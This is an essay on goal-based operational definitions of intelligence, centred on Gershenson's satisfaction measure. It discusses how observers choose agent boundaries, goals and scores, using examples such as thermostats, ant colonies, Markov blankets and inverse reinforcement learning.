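# Operational definitions of intelligence as goal satisfaction

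## What the definition says and where it comes from

An operational definition gives a procedure for deciding whether, or how far, a term applies. For example, we can define length operationally as the number we read off a ruler laid along an object. For about a century, psychologists, and later computer scientists, have looked for an operational definition of intelligence. In one family of attempts, based on goals, someone chooses a system, names a goal for it, scores how far it gets toward that goal, and asks whether it made that progress by processing information.

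Carlos Gershenson, a computer scientist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, stated this approach concisely in *Intelligence as Information Processing* (2021), his contribution to a collection on the analogy between brains and computers. Intelligence still has no agreed definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI).

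### The wording

Gershenson wrote in 2021 that an agent "can be described as intelligent if it transforms information", whether its own or its environment's, "to increase its 'satisfaction' σ". Satisfaction is a number from 0 to 1 that represents "the degree to which the goals of an agent have been fulfilled", and the definition does not specify a formula for calculating it. Gershenson adds that the definition requires an observer, because people define an agent's goals, boundaries and scale, and therefore its satisfaction.

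Most of these terms are broader than they look. Gershenson, in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, an earlier engineering work, called an agent "a description of an entity that acts on its environment". His examples were a trader in a market, a school of fish on a reef and a computer on a network. An agent is therefore a system described in a certain way. Whoever describes it draws a boundary around the system, and the environment is everything outside that boundary that affects the agent or is affected by it. Gershenson (2007), in *The World as Evolving Information*, applied the idea more broadly. A cell, a city, an electron or a star may count as an agent, since each interacts with its surroundings.

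The 2007 essay defines information just as broadly, as anything an agent can sense, perceive or observe, and computation as any change in information. Gershenson sorted the changes by where they happen. Information may change by itself. The agent may change while the information stays the same, as when someone rereads an old letter and interprets it differently. The agent may also alter information in its surroundings, which may change what another agent perceives. The 2021 definition reduces these cases to two, internal and external.

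With notions this broad, nearly every event transforms some information, so the first half of the definition excludes almost nothing. Any restriction has to come from the rise in satisfaction and from the word "to" that joins the two halves. That word has two possible meanings, and the article does not specify which is intended. It could mean that the agent transforms information in order to raise σ, in which case the observer needs evidence of the agent's goal. Or it could mean only that σ rises as a result of the transformation, in which case many lucky outcomes would also count as intelligence.

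It is also somewhat unclear whose satisfaction σ measures. In a footnote to the earlier methodology, Gershenson contrasts σ with the fitness function of a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions and keeps the best. Designers usually impose fitness from outside, he wrote, whereas σ is a property of the agents and can change with time. In the 2021 version, the observer defines the goals. The two statements are compatible if the observer tries to infer the goals from the agent's behaviour rather than simply imposing them, but the definition gives no method for inferring them.

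The 2021 article lists sustainability, survival, happiness, power, control and understanding as goals. Gershenson holds that they all amount to an agent propagating its own information. The definition does not depend on this claim about what agents want, which is doubtful because someone may spend a lifetime trying to understand something and tell no one.

### From Turing's test to an observer's verdict

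The definition traces back to Alan Turing's 1950 test. In the test, as described in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), an observer converses by teletype with a machine and a human, both trying to pass for human. On this account, a machine that fools a knowledgeable observer certainly deserves to be called intelligent. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the test one-sided, because a machine might be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one.

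In *Behaviour-Based Systems*, a chapter of his thesis, Gershenson quotes and endorses Mario Lagunez's generalisation of the Turing test. In Lagunez's version, before anyone can call a person, a robot or a system intelligent, it must perform an action, and a third party, the observer, must judge whether it performed the action intelligently. This removes the conversation, the imitation and the comparison with humans, along with the criterion for judging. Turing's observer has to decide which of the two participants is the human, while Lagunez's observer must choose her own question. Gershenson accepted that the judgement "depends entirely on the observer's criteria". His own criterion at the time was the ability to survive in one's environment, and he expected other people to have others.

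In the 2021 article he concludes that "there is no intrinsically intelligent behavior". He argues that judging whether an action is intelligent requires a criterion, and that criteria vary with the context and the judge's expectations, so the same action can count as intelligent or not. For example, a chess player might give away her queen and lose in ten moves. Those moves would be foolish if she meant to win, but rather good if she meant to keep her six-year-old opponent interested in chess.

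The example supports a narrower claim than the slogan does, which is that we cannot judge behaviour without knowing its goal. It does not show that the judgement is still partly a matter of taste once the goal is known. Gershenson argued in *Contextuality* that judgements depend on context, but that this does not mean "anything goes", because people learn most of their contexts from one another and test them against the same world.

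Gershenson and Heylighen had reasoned the same way about self-organization. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, they showed that one system can look self-organizing or self-disorganizing depending on the level at which somebody describes it. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) also makes intelligence depend strictly on the observer, who measures how well an entity survives in a given environment. A human watching a pendulum can imagine stopping or smashing it, and so can easily see that it lacks intelligence. An observer with much poorer capacities would end up with a very odd notion of intelligence.

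The 2021 definition supplies the criterion that Lagunez's suggestion lacks. Lagunez's observer judges the act itself, whereas Gershenson's observer first chooses the goals, the boundary and the scale, and the answer then depends on whether σ increased. The observer still has as much freedom, but uses it at the start, where other people can see the choices and try different ones.

### Brains, swarms and computers

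Gershenson wanted a way to compare systems made of different materials. In *Intelligence as Information Processing*, he argued that it is problematic to ask whether a brain, a swarm or a computer is intelligent while there is no agreed definition of intelligence. He borrowed the usual strategy of AI and artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in artificial systems), which is to set aside what a system is made of and describe its organisation in terms of information. An agent may then be an organism or a whole colony, with a σ that an external observer defines for it. A brain is only part of an agent. Plants, bacterial colonies, robots and societies all become candidates for intelligence.

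The article also compares brains with swarms. Mammal brains can have about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and the largest locust swarms on record, which covered 200 square kilometres, had about 100 billion insects. In theory, the difference in material need not affect what brains and swarms can compute. In practice, brains process far more information because neurons interact within milliseconds, while insects take seconds and interact only with their neighbours.

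That comparison is sensible, but it uses counts and speeds rather than σ. It would be hard to use σ instead, because scores for different goals are not comparable. If a colony scores 0.8 at finding food and a computer scores 0.8 at chess, that does not make them equally intelligent. The definition puts brains, swarms and computers in one class but does not rank them.

### What makes a definition operational

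The demand that a concept come with a procedure goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman's 1927 book *The Logic of Modern Physics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the demand grew partly out of his laboratory work at Harvard, where he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new measures. Einstein's treatment of time also influenced him, because it showed that judging whether two distant events are simultaneous takes a different operation from judging two events in the same place, which physicists had overlooked for generations.

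Bridgman concluded that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, the distance to the moon by timing light, and the distance to a star by a long chain of inference. Bridgman held that because these operations differ, they define what are, strictly speaking, different concepts, and each should have its own name. He allowed scientists to keep a single name where two procedures give the same numbers wherever both apply.

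The standard objection is that if every procedure defines its own concept, concepts multiply without end. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1966 that science would split into many separate concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is a simple and unified account of nature. Bridgman held that scientists should not assume unity before demonstrating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with a related objection about validity. If a measuring procedure is the whole meaning of a term, the procedure is automatically correct, and nobody can ask whether it measures the right thing.

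Psychologists had faced the problem before Bridgman's book appeared. In a 1923 article, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and meant it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote the line as dogmatism. He answered the charge that each test defines its own intelligence by pointing out that when a large group takes one test and then another, the differences between individuals come out approximately the same. He inferred from such correlations that a common factor lay behind the scores, but he cautioned that it covered little, since some competent army surgeons did badly on the army's tests.

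Gershenson's definition is a template that becomes operational once an observer specifies a goal, a way of scoring it, and the other details. On Bridgman's strict rule, each way of filling it in yields a new concept, such as intelligence at keeping a room warm or intelligence at winning chess games. Boring could relate his tests to one another because the same people took all of them. A thermostat cannot take a chess test, so for many pairs of goals that check is impossible. Where two procedures do apply to the same systems, an observer can and should check whether they agree. It seems best to read the template as later psychologists read their own operational definitions, as a provisional tool for studying something that the procedure does not fully define. That reading also fits the remark in the 2021 article that we may learn more from several definitions of one phenomenon than from a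 single rigid one.

### Earlier definitions by goals

Several people defined intelligence through goals before Gershenson. McCarthy called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, the engineer James Albus (1991) defined it as whatever produces successful behaviour, where success means reaching subgoals that serve the system's ultimate goal. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes one from a 2000 book by Ray Kurzweil, who defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. It also includes Ben Goertzel's 2006 definition, "achieving complex goals in complex environments".

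Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, groups Albus, Kurzweil and Goertzel together and says their approach lets people evaluate a system by its observed behaviour, without a theory of the mind. But Molina also says the measure of success changes with the kind of task, so the approach gives no general criterion for telling intelligent systems from unintelligent ones.

The 2021 definition omits Kurzweil's limited resources, Goertzel's complex environments, and the wide range of environments that Legg and Hutter require in their own definition. An agent therefore satisfies it by raising its σ once, in one easy situation, even if it uses enormous resources to do so. Gershenson adds an explicit observer and requires the agent to transform information. This requirement is close to McCarthy's "computational part". A boulder that rolls to the bottom of a hill may end up where somebody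 wanted it, but hardly anyone would say that it got there by computing.

### Information in bits

To make the information requirement checkable, an observer needs a way to measure information. The usual one comes from Claude Shannon, who worked it out in 1948 for telecommunications. His central quantity, entropy, measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome before learning it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is

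H = −Σ p log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, since one yes-or-no answer settles the matter. A choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits: one question halves the options to two, and a second leaves one. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

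I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where the last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Imagine an animal in front of four doors, with food behind one of them at random. Its uncertainty is 2 bits, and a blind choice finds the food a quarter of the time. Now a lamp shows whether the food is on the left or on the right. Two doors remain, so 1 bit of uncertainty is left and the lamp has supplied 1 bit. An animal that follows the lamp succeeds half the time. If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, it supplies about 0.53 bits and the success rate falls to 45 per cent.

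An animal that ignores the lamp still finds the food only a quarter of the time, however many bits the lamp carries. Shannon's measure counts bits but does not measure their usefulness, a limit that Gershenson acknowledges. Following Wittgenstein, he takes the meaning of information to be the use that an agent makes of it. He gives the example of a Braitenberg vehicle, a toy machine whose sensors drive its wheels through very simple wiring. If its light sensors are replaced with microphones, the vehicle steers by sound instead of light, and the same internal signals acquire a different meaning.

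### The choices, for a thermostat

Even for a candidate for intelligence as simple as a household thermostat, an observer has to choose a boundary, a scale, a goal and a score. The boundary could contain only the box on the wall with its sensor and switch, or also the boiler, or also the people who turn the dial. The scale could be the seconds in which the switch acts, the hours over which the room warms or the winter covered by the fuel bill. The obvious goal is to hold the living room at 20 °C, though the gas company or a thrifty landlord might propose another. The score could be the share of hours in which the room stays within a degree of 20.

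An increase in the score σ has to be measured against a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system or without the information it uses. A good thermostat that holds a room steady through a freezing night does not raise σ during that night, because σ starts near 1 and stays there. The observer must also check that the system uses information. A clock timer that repeats last night's switching would do equally well on an identical night without sensing temperature. On a changeable night, an observer could learn nearly all there is to know about whether the room was too cold from the thermostat's switching, up to 1 bit if it is too cold half the time, but little from the timer's.

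The evaluator must also choose which situations to test, such as a mild October evening or a January with the window open, and whether to count burnt gas against the result. These choices together make up the frame, and any verdict is relative to a frame. In the obvious frame, the thermostat passes because it transforms a temperature reading into a switch position and so keeps σ above the baseline, and nothing in Gershenson's wording excludes it. Someone who finds this absurd can require harder goals or more varied situations, but will then be judging in a different frame.

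The boundary between agent and environment has to be chosen early, because the other choices refer to it. In the goal "keep the room at 20 °C", the thermostat is the agent and the room is the environment it acts on. If the agent is the whole house instead, the warmth of the room is part of the agent's internal state, and the environment is the gas main and the winter air.

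## Choosing the boundary and scale of the system

Gershenson's definition in *Intelligence as Information Processing* leaves both the boundary and the scale of the agent to whoever defines the goals. Some choices are unreasonable, such as treating a thermostat and an unrelated animal as one agent, but several sensible ones usually remain, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same events.

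### A thermostat with and without its boiler

In an invented example, a January night lasts ten hours, and σ is again the share of hours in which the living room stays within a degree of 20 °C. The thermostat and boiler together keep it in that range for nine hours, so σ is 0.9. The baseline is the same night without the agent, so it depends on the boundary, which determines what the observer removes.

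Suppose the boiler is small, and its full output matches the heat that the house loses on such a night. If the agent is the box on the wall, the observer removes the box and lets the boiler run continuously. The room still spends nine hours in range, so the box contributed nothing. If the agent is the box plus the boiler, the observer removes both, the room stays in range for only the first hour, and the agent has raised σ from 0.1 to 0.9. That increase came from heat, not information, and an observer who never checks for this will classify a stove as intelligent. The observer also has to decide what the boiler would do without the box, because if it would have stayed off, the box gets credit for the whole increase.

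The boundary also affects which goals seem fair. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat still correctly calls for heat whenever the room is too cold. An observer who counts only the thermostat as the system might score its switching, give it a 1 and blame the environment for the cold. An observer who includes the boiler would judge the system by the room's temperature and give it a score near 0. A repairman looking for the fault needs the first score, while the family in the cold room will care more about the second.

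### An ant and its colony

Gershenson allows either an organism or a colony to be the agent, and he points out that in insect swarms information processing, reproduction and selection all happen at the level of the colony. Suppose an ant has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the day if it stays in the nest and a 90 per cent chance if it follows a scent trail out to look for food. If its goal is its own survival, following the trail lowers σ from 0.99 to 0.90, and the ant looks stupid. Suppose also that the colony gets a tenth of the food it needs if all the foragers stay in the nest, and eight tenths if they go out. If the colony is the agent and food is the goal, the same responses to the same scent raise σ from 0.1 to 0.8.

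The ant's real goal may be to feed the colony, in which case it does well, but an observer who picks that goal by looking at the colony is already working at the larger scale. Watson (2023), writing about goal-directed behaviour in biology, argues that a system can have more agency than the sum of its parts. If so, a colony might pass a test that every one of its ants fails.

Gershenson and Heylighen give a numerical example of a similar effect. Their system has four detailed states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy rises from 1.72 to 1.97 bits, so the system seems to become less ordered. For an observer who sees only whether the system is in an "a" state or a "b" state, entropy falls slightly, from 1 to 0.97 bits. If the observer instead groups a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, entropy rises from 0.72 to 1 bit, so the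 result depends on how the states are grouped as well as on the level of detail.

One proposal is to choose the level at which the system's behaviour is easiest to predict, where the present state leaves the least average uncertainty about the next. This is useful advice, but the observer must first decide what is worth predicting, because a description with a single state, such as "the colony exists", is perfectly predictable but useless.

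The choice of scale also includes the period over which satisfaction is measured. In his methodology for designing self-organizing systems, Gershenson warns that satisfaction can fall over a short period and rise over a longer one. For example, a colony that sends out scouts at dawn has less energy by mid-morning but may have much more by evening.

### Grouping what interacts

Gershenson advises designers to draw boundaries around semi-independent modules, which have their own goals and dynamics and interact little with their surroundings. He starts with space and time, grouping variables that are close together and interact constantly into one element, so that elements interact with each other only occasionally. He says biologists identify genes this way, by noticing nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA) that stay together and act together to perform a function, which an observer can treat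 as the gene's goal. Modules can also contain other modules. In a research institute, the researchers, the research groups and the institute itself can all be agents, each with its own σ.

On this advice, the thermostat and the boiler are probably two modules, since only one simple signal passes between them, while the burner and the pump inside the boiler constantly work together. But the whole heating system is also a module, and so is the house. Similarly, an ant and its colony are both modules. The advice rules out many bad boundaries, such as one around half an ant, but the observer must still choose among the nested modules.

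Gershenson also uses satisfaction to decide which elements belong to a system. He treats a system's satisfaction, σ, as a function of the satisfactions of its elements, and he no longer counts elements as part of the system if they lower its σ while raising their own. For example, healthy cells are easy to describe as parts of an organism, but he thinks cancerous cells are better described as parasites because their goals differ from the organism's.

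This rule is circular, because the observer needs the system's σ to decide which elements belong, but must already know which elements belong to say whose σ it is. Gershenson acknowledges this, calling it "a useful tautology" that raising the satisfaction of the parts raises that of the whole once the observer has left out the troublesome elements. Applied strictly, the rule would also let an observer make any system look better by excluding whatever went wrong inside it. That is very unlikely to be the intention, because much of the methodology is about reducing "friction" between elements of the same system, such as drivers who compete for road space and need traffic lights. The rule makes more sense when applied to lasting opposition than to every conflict.

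Gershenson also measures how much an element depends on a system, by subtracting the satisfaction it would have alone from the satisfaction it has inside the system. An ant that would score 0.1 alone and scores 0.9 in its colony has a dependence of 0.8. The average over all the elements measures how integrated the system is. He considers a new, higher-level system fully formed when its elements can no longer reach their goals alone, as with the cells of an animal. Dependence alone does not show that an element is part of a system, since a tumour cell would also die outside the body and a tapeworm needs its host. The observer also has to know what the element does to the system to tell a part from a parasite.

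### Markov blankets

Statistics has a more exact version of the idea that a module interacts little with its surroundings. A Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s, is a set of variables that screens off what is inside it from everything outside. To someone who knows the values in the blanket, nothing outside gives any further information about the inside. In terms of mutual information,

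I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

where the bar means "given that the blanket is known".

For example, suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, the room matches the weather 90 per cent of the time, and the thermostat's reading matches the room 90 per cent of the time. The reading then matches the weather 82 per cent of the time and carries about 0.32 bits of information about it. For someone who already knows the room's temperature, the reading adds no information about the weather, because the weather affects the reading only through the room.

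An observer who knows which variables cause which can work out the blanket of any variable. It consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. To see why the last group is included, suppose that the boiler lights either when the thermostat's switch closes or when someone presses a button. If the boiler is lit and nobody has pressed the button, the switch must have closed. The button therefore belongs in the switch's blanket, because it gives information about the switch even though neither affects the other.

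The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to mark off organisms from their surroundings. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a thermostat these would be the sensor and the switch.

A blanket is useful for checking a proposed boundary, but it does not distinguish agents from other things, because every variable in such a network has a blanket, and so does a stone. The blanket also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out the room's temperature, nothing in the model screens the thermostat from the weather. Feedback is a further complication, because the thermostat and the room affect each other over many hours. If the thermostat has a memory, both may carry traces of past exchanges that the present state of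 the sensor and the switch does not reveal.

### Asking what would change the behaviour

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm counts as an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A stone that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

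Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. An experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, and checks whether it switches to stepping left. If it does, it had been stepping right because that was likely to get the cheese.

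The full procedure starts from a list of variables, here the mouse's step, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter changes how one variable depends on its causes, holds the rest fixed and records what responds. Two more experiments separate decisions from goals:

- Make the step have no effect on anything. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding for the sake of the consequences, and the step is a decision.
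- Make the mouse's position irrelevant to getting the cheese. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it valued the position only as a means, and the cheese is the goal.

Decisions and goals linked in this way belong to one agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct structure if, among other assumptions, agents respond optimally to every change and the experimenter can alter each relationship at will. Altering each relationship is feasible in a simulation but much harder with an ant colony.

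By this test, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the device would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat learning programs the same way. After training, the frozen policy alone generally fails the test, while the training process passes. This test is stricter than Gershenson's definition, under which a thermostat can qualify by itself, and it extends the system's boundary back in time to include the design process.

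The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter lists. Kenton and colleagues show this with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings. If all three are listed, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the goal if the readings are left out. Kenton and colleagues regard all three results as reasonable and call the choice of variables a frame. David Abel and colleagues have since argued that agency in general depends on a frame.

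Some frames are still mistakes. One common kind of learning program has a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model can accurately treat these as two agents, because the critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor aims at actions that the critic rates highly. A coarser model can accurately treat them as one agent that pursues reward. But a model that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

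The procedure can also merge agents that should be separate. When a human and a robot share one goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. Ants that worked purely for their colony would presumably be merged too, but that result seems fairly sensible.

### What moves when the line moves

The boundary between agent and environment can also fall inside a machine. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before they use it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this step could be counted as part of the game or part of the player. The program behaves identically either way, but its optimal value function, the reward that the best possible play would bring from each situation onwards, is generally different, because a player that sees the full image can distinguish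 situations that look the same in the small one.

Jiang gives an example with two equally likely situations and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The program cannot distinguish the situations and predicts 0.5 for both. If this limitation is treated as part of the program, every prediction is wrong by 0.5, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is below 0. If the limitation is treated as part of the environment, there is one situation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right, and the theorem guarantees 0.5. The program's actual average reward is 0.5 in both cases. Jiang also proved a guarantee that does not depend on where the boundary between program and environment is drawn, using only the program's predictions and averages over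 the data.

The same problem can affect σ. A score that counts actual results, such as hours in range, does not change when an observer moves a component across the boundary, but a score that compares results with the best possible ones may change. Suppose a robot with a blurred camera sorts 70 per cent of parcels correctly, nobody could do better from its images, and a clear view would allow perfect sorting. The robot scores 1 if the camera is part of the environment, because it has done as well as possible with the images it receives, but 0.7 if the camera is part of the robot.

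*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) makes the argument in terms of physics. When a system pursues a goal, many starting states lead to a few final ones, as when a football can start anywhere on the pitch and end up in the net. The system's entropy therefore falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the starting state cannot disappear and must have gone somewhere the observer is not tracking.

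Samengo's main example is the thought experiment of Maxwell's demon. A gas fills two chambers joined by a small door, which the demon opens only to molecules coming from the right. Eventually all the gas is on the left. To an observer who leaves the demon outside the boundary, the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking. If the boundary includes the demon and its memory, entropy stays constant, because the demon has recorded where the molecules were. Similarly, a heated room ends up at 20 °C however cold it was at dusk, but anyone who reads the gas meter can tell roughly how cold it was.

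Samengo compares observers to tailors, who cut agents out of the world in a way that makes goals appear. For instance, people count what grows every spring as the plant, but not the dirt it leaves on the ground in autumn. Not every cut is equally good, however. On Samengo's account, observers ascribe goals because doing so lets them make predictions with little effort, and those predictions can fail. If the demon doesn't work on weekends, the theory that the gas wants to shrink will make wrong predictions on those days.

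But I find nothing in this argument that requires intelligence. A cup of coffee ends at room temperature whether it started hot or iced, so by this standard an observer could attribute a goal to it. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy makes this possible, but adds that observers do not bother to attribute goals when the source of the order is obvious.

### Doing without the line

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) treats agent and environment as a single system. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. He imagines builders in a sealed chamber with materials, food and a blueprint for a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it, and the chamber still ends up containing the house. A satellite is not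 an optimizing system, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push.

A ball in a valley also qualifies as an optimizing system, as it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It is easy to say which part of that system does the optimizing. A tree also grows towards its full size even after losing some branches, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of it is optimizing and which part is being optimized.

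This is a fair point about trees, and perhaps about colonies. But an observer still has to choose the target set and draw an outer boundary wide enough to include the builders' food and power supply. Flint's definition mostly moves the boundary outwards rather than removing it. Kenton and colleagues add that his definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. We need to know this to say whether the thermostat, as opposed to the whole house, is intelligent.

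Flint offers a way to look for a boundary between agent and environment, which is to see how the system responds to disturbances. He treats the separation between the two as a matter of degree, which he calls duality. A robot that is moving a vase can cope if someone shifts the vase, but many small changes to the robot itself will stop it working. In the heated house, the room recovers after someone opens a window for a minute, but not after someone bends the thermostat's sensor, which suggests drawing the boundary around the thermostat. A colony that replaces its lost foragers is harder to divide this way and is more like the tree.

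### Agents that are still forming

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object instead that goal-based definitions overlook how agents and their goals form. Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, presupposes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment that exists independently of it, a well-defined goal and some capacity to pursue that goal. But the boundary and the goals have to form first, often gradually, and Weinbaum and Veitas think this process may itself be a kind of intelligence that the definition leaves out. They argue that general intelligence begins with forming problems, well before solving them. A single universal goal would not help either, since any action that served one part of it would damage another.

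Gershenson's definition is less exposed to this than Legg and Hutter's because he does not treat the boundary as a fact about the world. An observer can redraw it as an embryo grows or a company splits in two, or widen it to include the process that formed the agent, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat and its designers. But the observer can't calculate σ for any of these boundaries without a goal, and while the goals are still forming there may be nothing definite to score.

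Weinbaum and Veitas do not offer a replacement procedure. They concede that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly" and present it as a complement to the usual one. It therefore cannot serve as an operational definition, though it describes something that such definitions miss. A woman who has left her job to start a company without yet knowing what it will sell may be doing some of the most intelligent work of her life, but an observer cannot score that work until somebody names a goal.

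## Assigning a goal and testing whether the system pursues it

An observer can assign a goal to anything, including a rock. If the rock's goal is to be a rock, it achieves that goal perfectly and its σ is 1. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, made a similar remark in *Mind is About Information* (2001). He said that we can describe a rock's inactivity as a choice only if we first give the rock the purpose of staying where it is.

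Gershenson's definition excludes the rock, which would have stayed a rock without processing any information, but an observer can still choose a goal to fit the behaviour of a system that does process information. Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it heats the room when the room is warm and stops when it is cold. It fails badly if its goal is to hold the room at 20 °C, but scores close to 1 if an observer decides that its goal is to keep the room away from 20 °C, and that score depends on information from its sensor. An observer who may choose the goal after watching the behaviour can find intelligence almost anywhere, so there must be a way to show that a proposed goal is wrong.

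### Any behaviour is best for some goal

One can construct a goal to fit any behaviour by giving the system one point whenever it does what it in fact does, and nothing otherwise. A chess player who loses in ten moves then gets full marks, because the goal assigned to her was to play exactly those ten moves.

Researchers met this problem early in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out from a system's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. (A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent's observations lead to its actions.) Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition from the standard theory of optimal decisions. For every state s and every alternative action a,

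Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward that the policy goes on to collect from there. In words, no other action leads on average to a better future.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every V is zero, both sides of the inequality are zero, and the condition holds whatever the policy does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but they always exist. To rule them out, Ng and Russell looked among the rewards that fit for one under which the observed actions beat the next-best actions by a wide margin, and they favoured small rewards over large ones. These preferences are sensible but come from the observer, not from the behaviour.

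Perhaps the observer could simply choose the simplest explanation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed why this fails, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an explanation of behaviour into two parts, a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, with all its skills and biases. A pair of these fits if it produces the observed policy. Three kinds of pair always fit:

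- The system wants to do exactly what it does, and plans perfectly.
- It wants to do anything except what it does, and plans perfectly badly.
- It wants nothing, and its planner is just a list of habits.

All three explanations are nearly as simple as possible. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and these three add almost nothing to it. Most people would instead give an explanation such as "she wants to win but overlooks threats to her queen". This separates the player's wishes from her mistakes, so it is probably more complex, and a preference for simplicity then counts against it.

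Even an observer who knows the system's complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, needs other assumptions to single out one goal, so more observation would not help. In practice, background knowledge supplies plenty of these assumptions. For example, we know that people mostly play chess to win and that the thermostat came with instructions explaining its purpose. An observer who relies on such knowledge should say so, because somebody with different background knowledge could reasonably assign another goal.

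### When a goal is a useful description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and most later work builds on this test. When we ascribe goals, we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, treating the system as a rational agent that does whatever its beliefs and desires recommend. We can instead take the physical stance, and predict the system from what we know about its construction and the laws of physics.

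In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) apply this to three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. This network plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but anyone can understand "it wants to win at Go".

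McCarthy's goal-based definition of intelligence leaves open what it means for a system to have a goal, and Sutton used the intentional stance to complete it. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) says that a system has a goal if thinking about its outcomes gives us a more useful understanding of it than thinking about its mechanisms. He had said the same in a short 2016 essay, where he explains that having a goal depends on the relationship between a system and an observer. A homeowner finds it most useful to think of the thermostat as keeping the temperature constant, but the repairman has to think about its parts, so for him it has no goal. Similarly, a weak player does best to assume that a chess program is trying to checkmate her, while the programmer may know that it looks only a few moves ahead and can use this to beat it.

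Requiring a goal description to be useful rules out saying that a rock wants to be a rock, since that predicts nothing we did not already know. It also rules out a goal fitted to a losing chess player's moves, because nobody can state that goal without first listing the moves. But a description can be useful for one purpose and not for another. A repairman can predict a room's temperature from the thermostat's goal and need to know its mechanism only when he opens the case. If having a goal depended on what was useful to him at the time, the thermostat would lose its goal when he began the repair. It seems better to specify what the description is for, and prediction is the easiest use to score.

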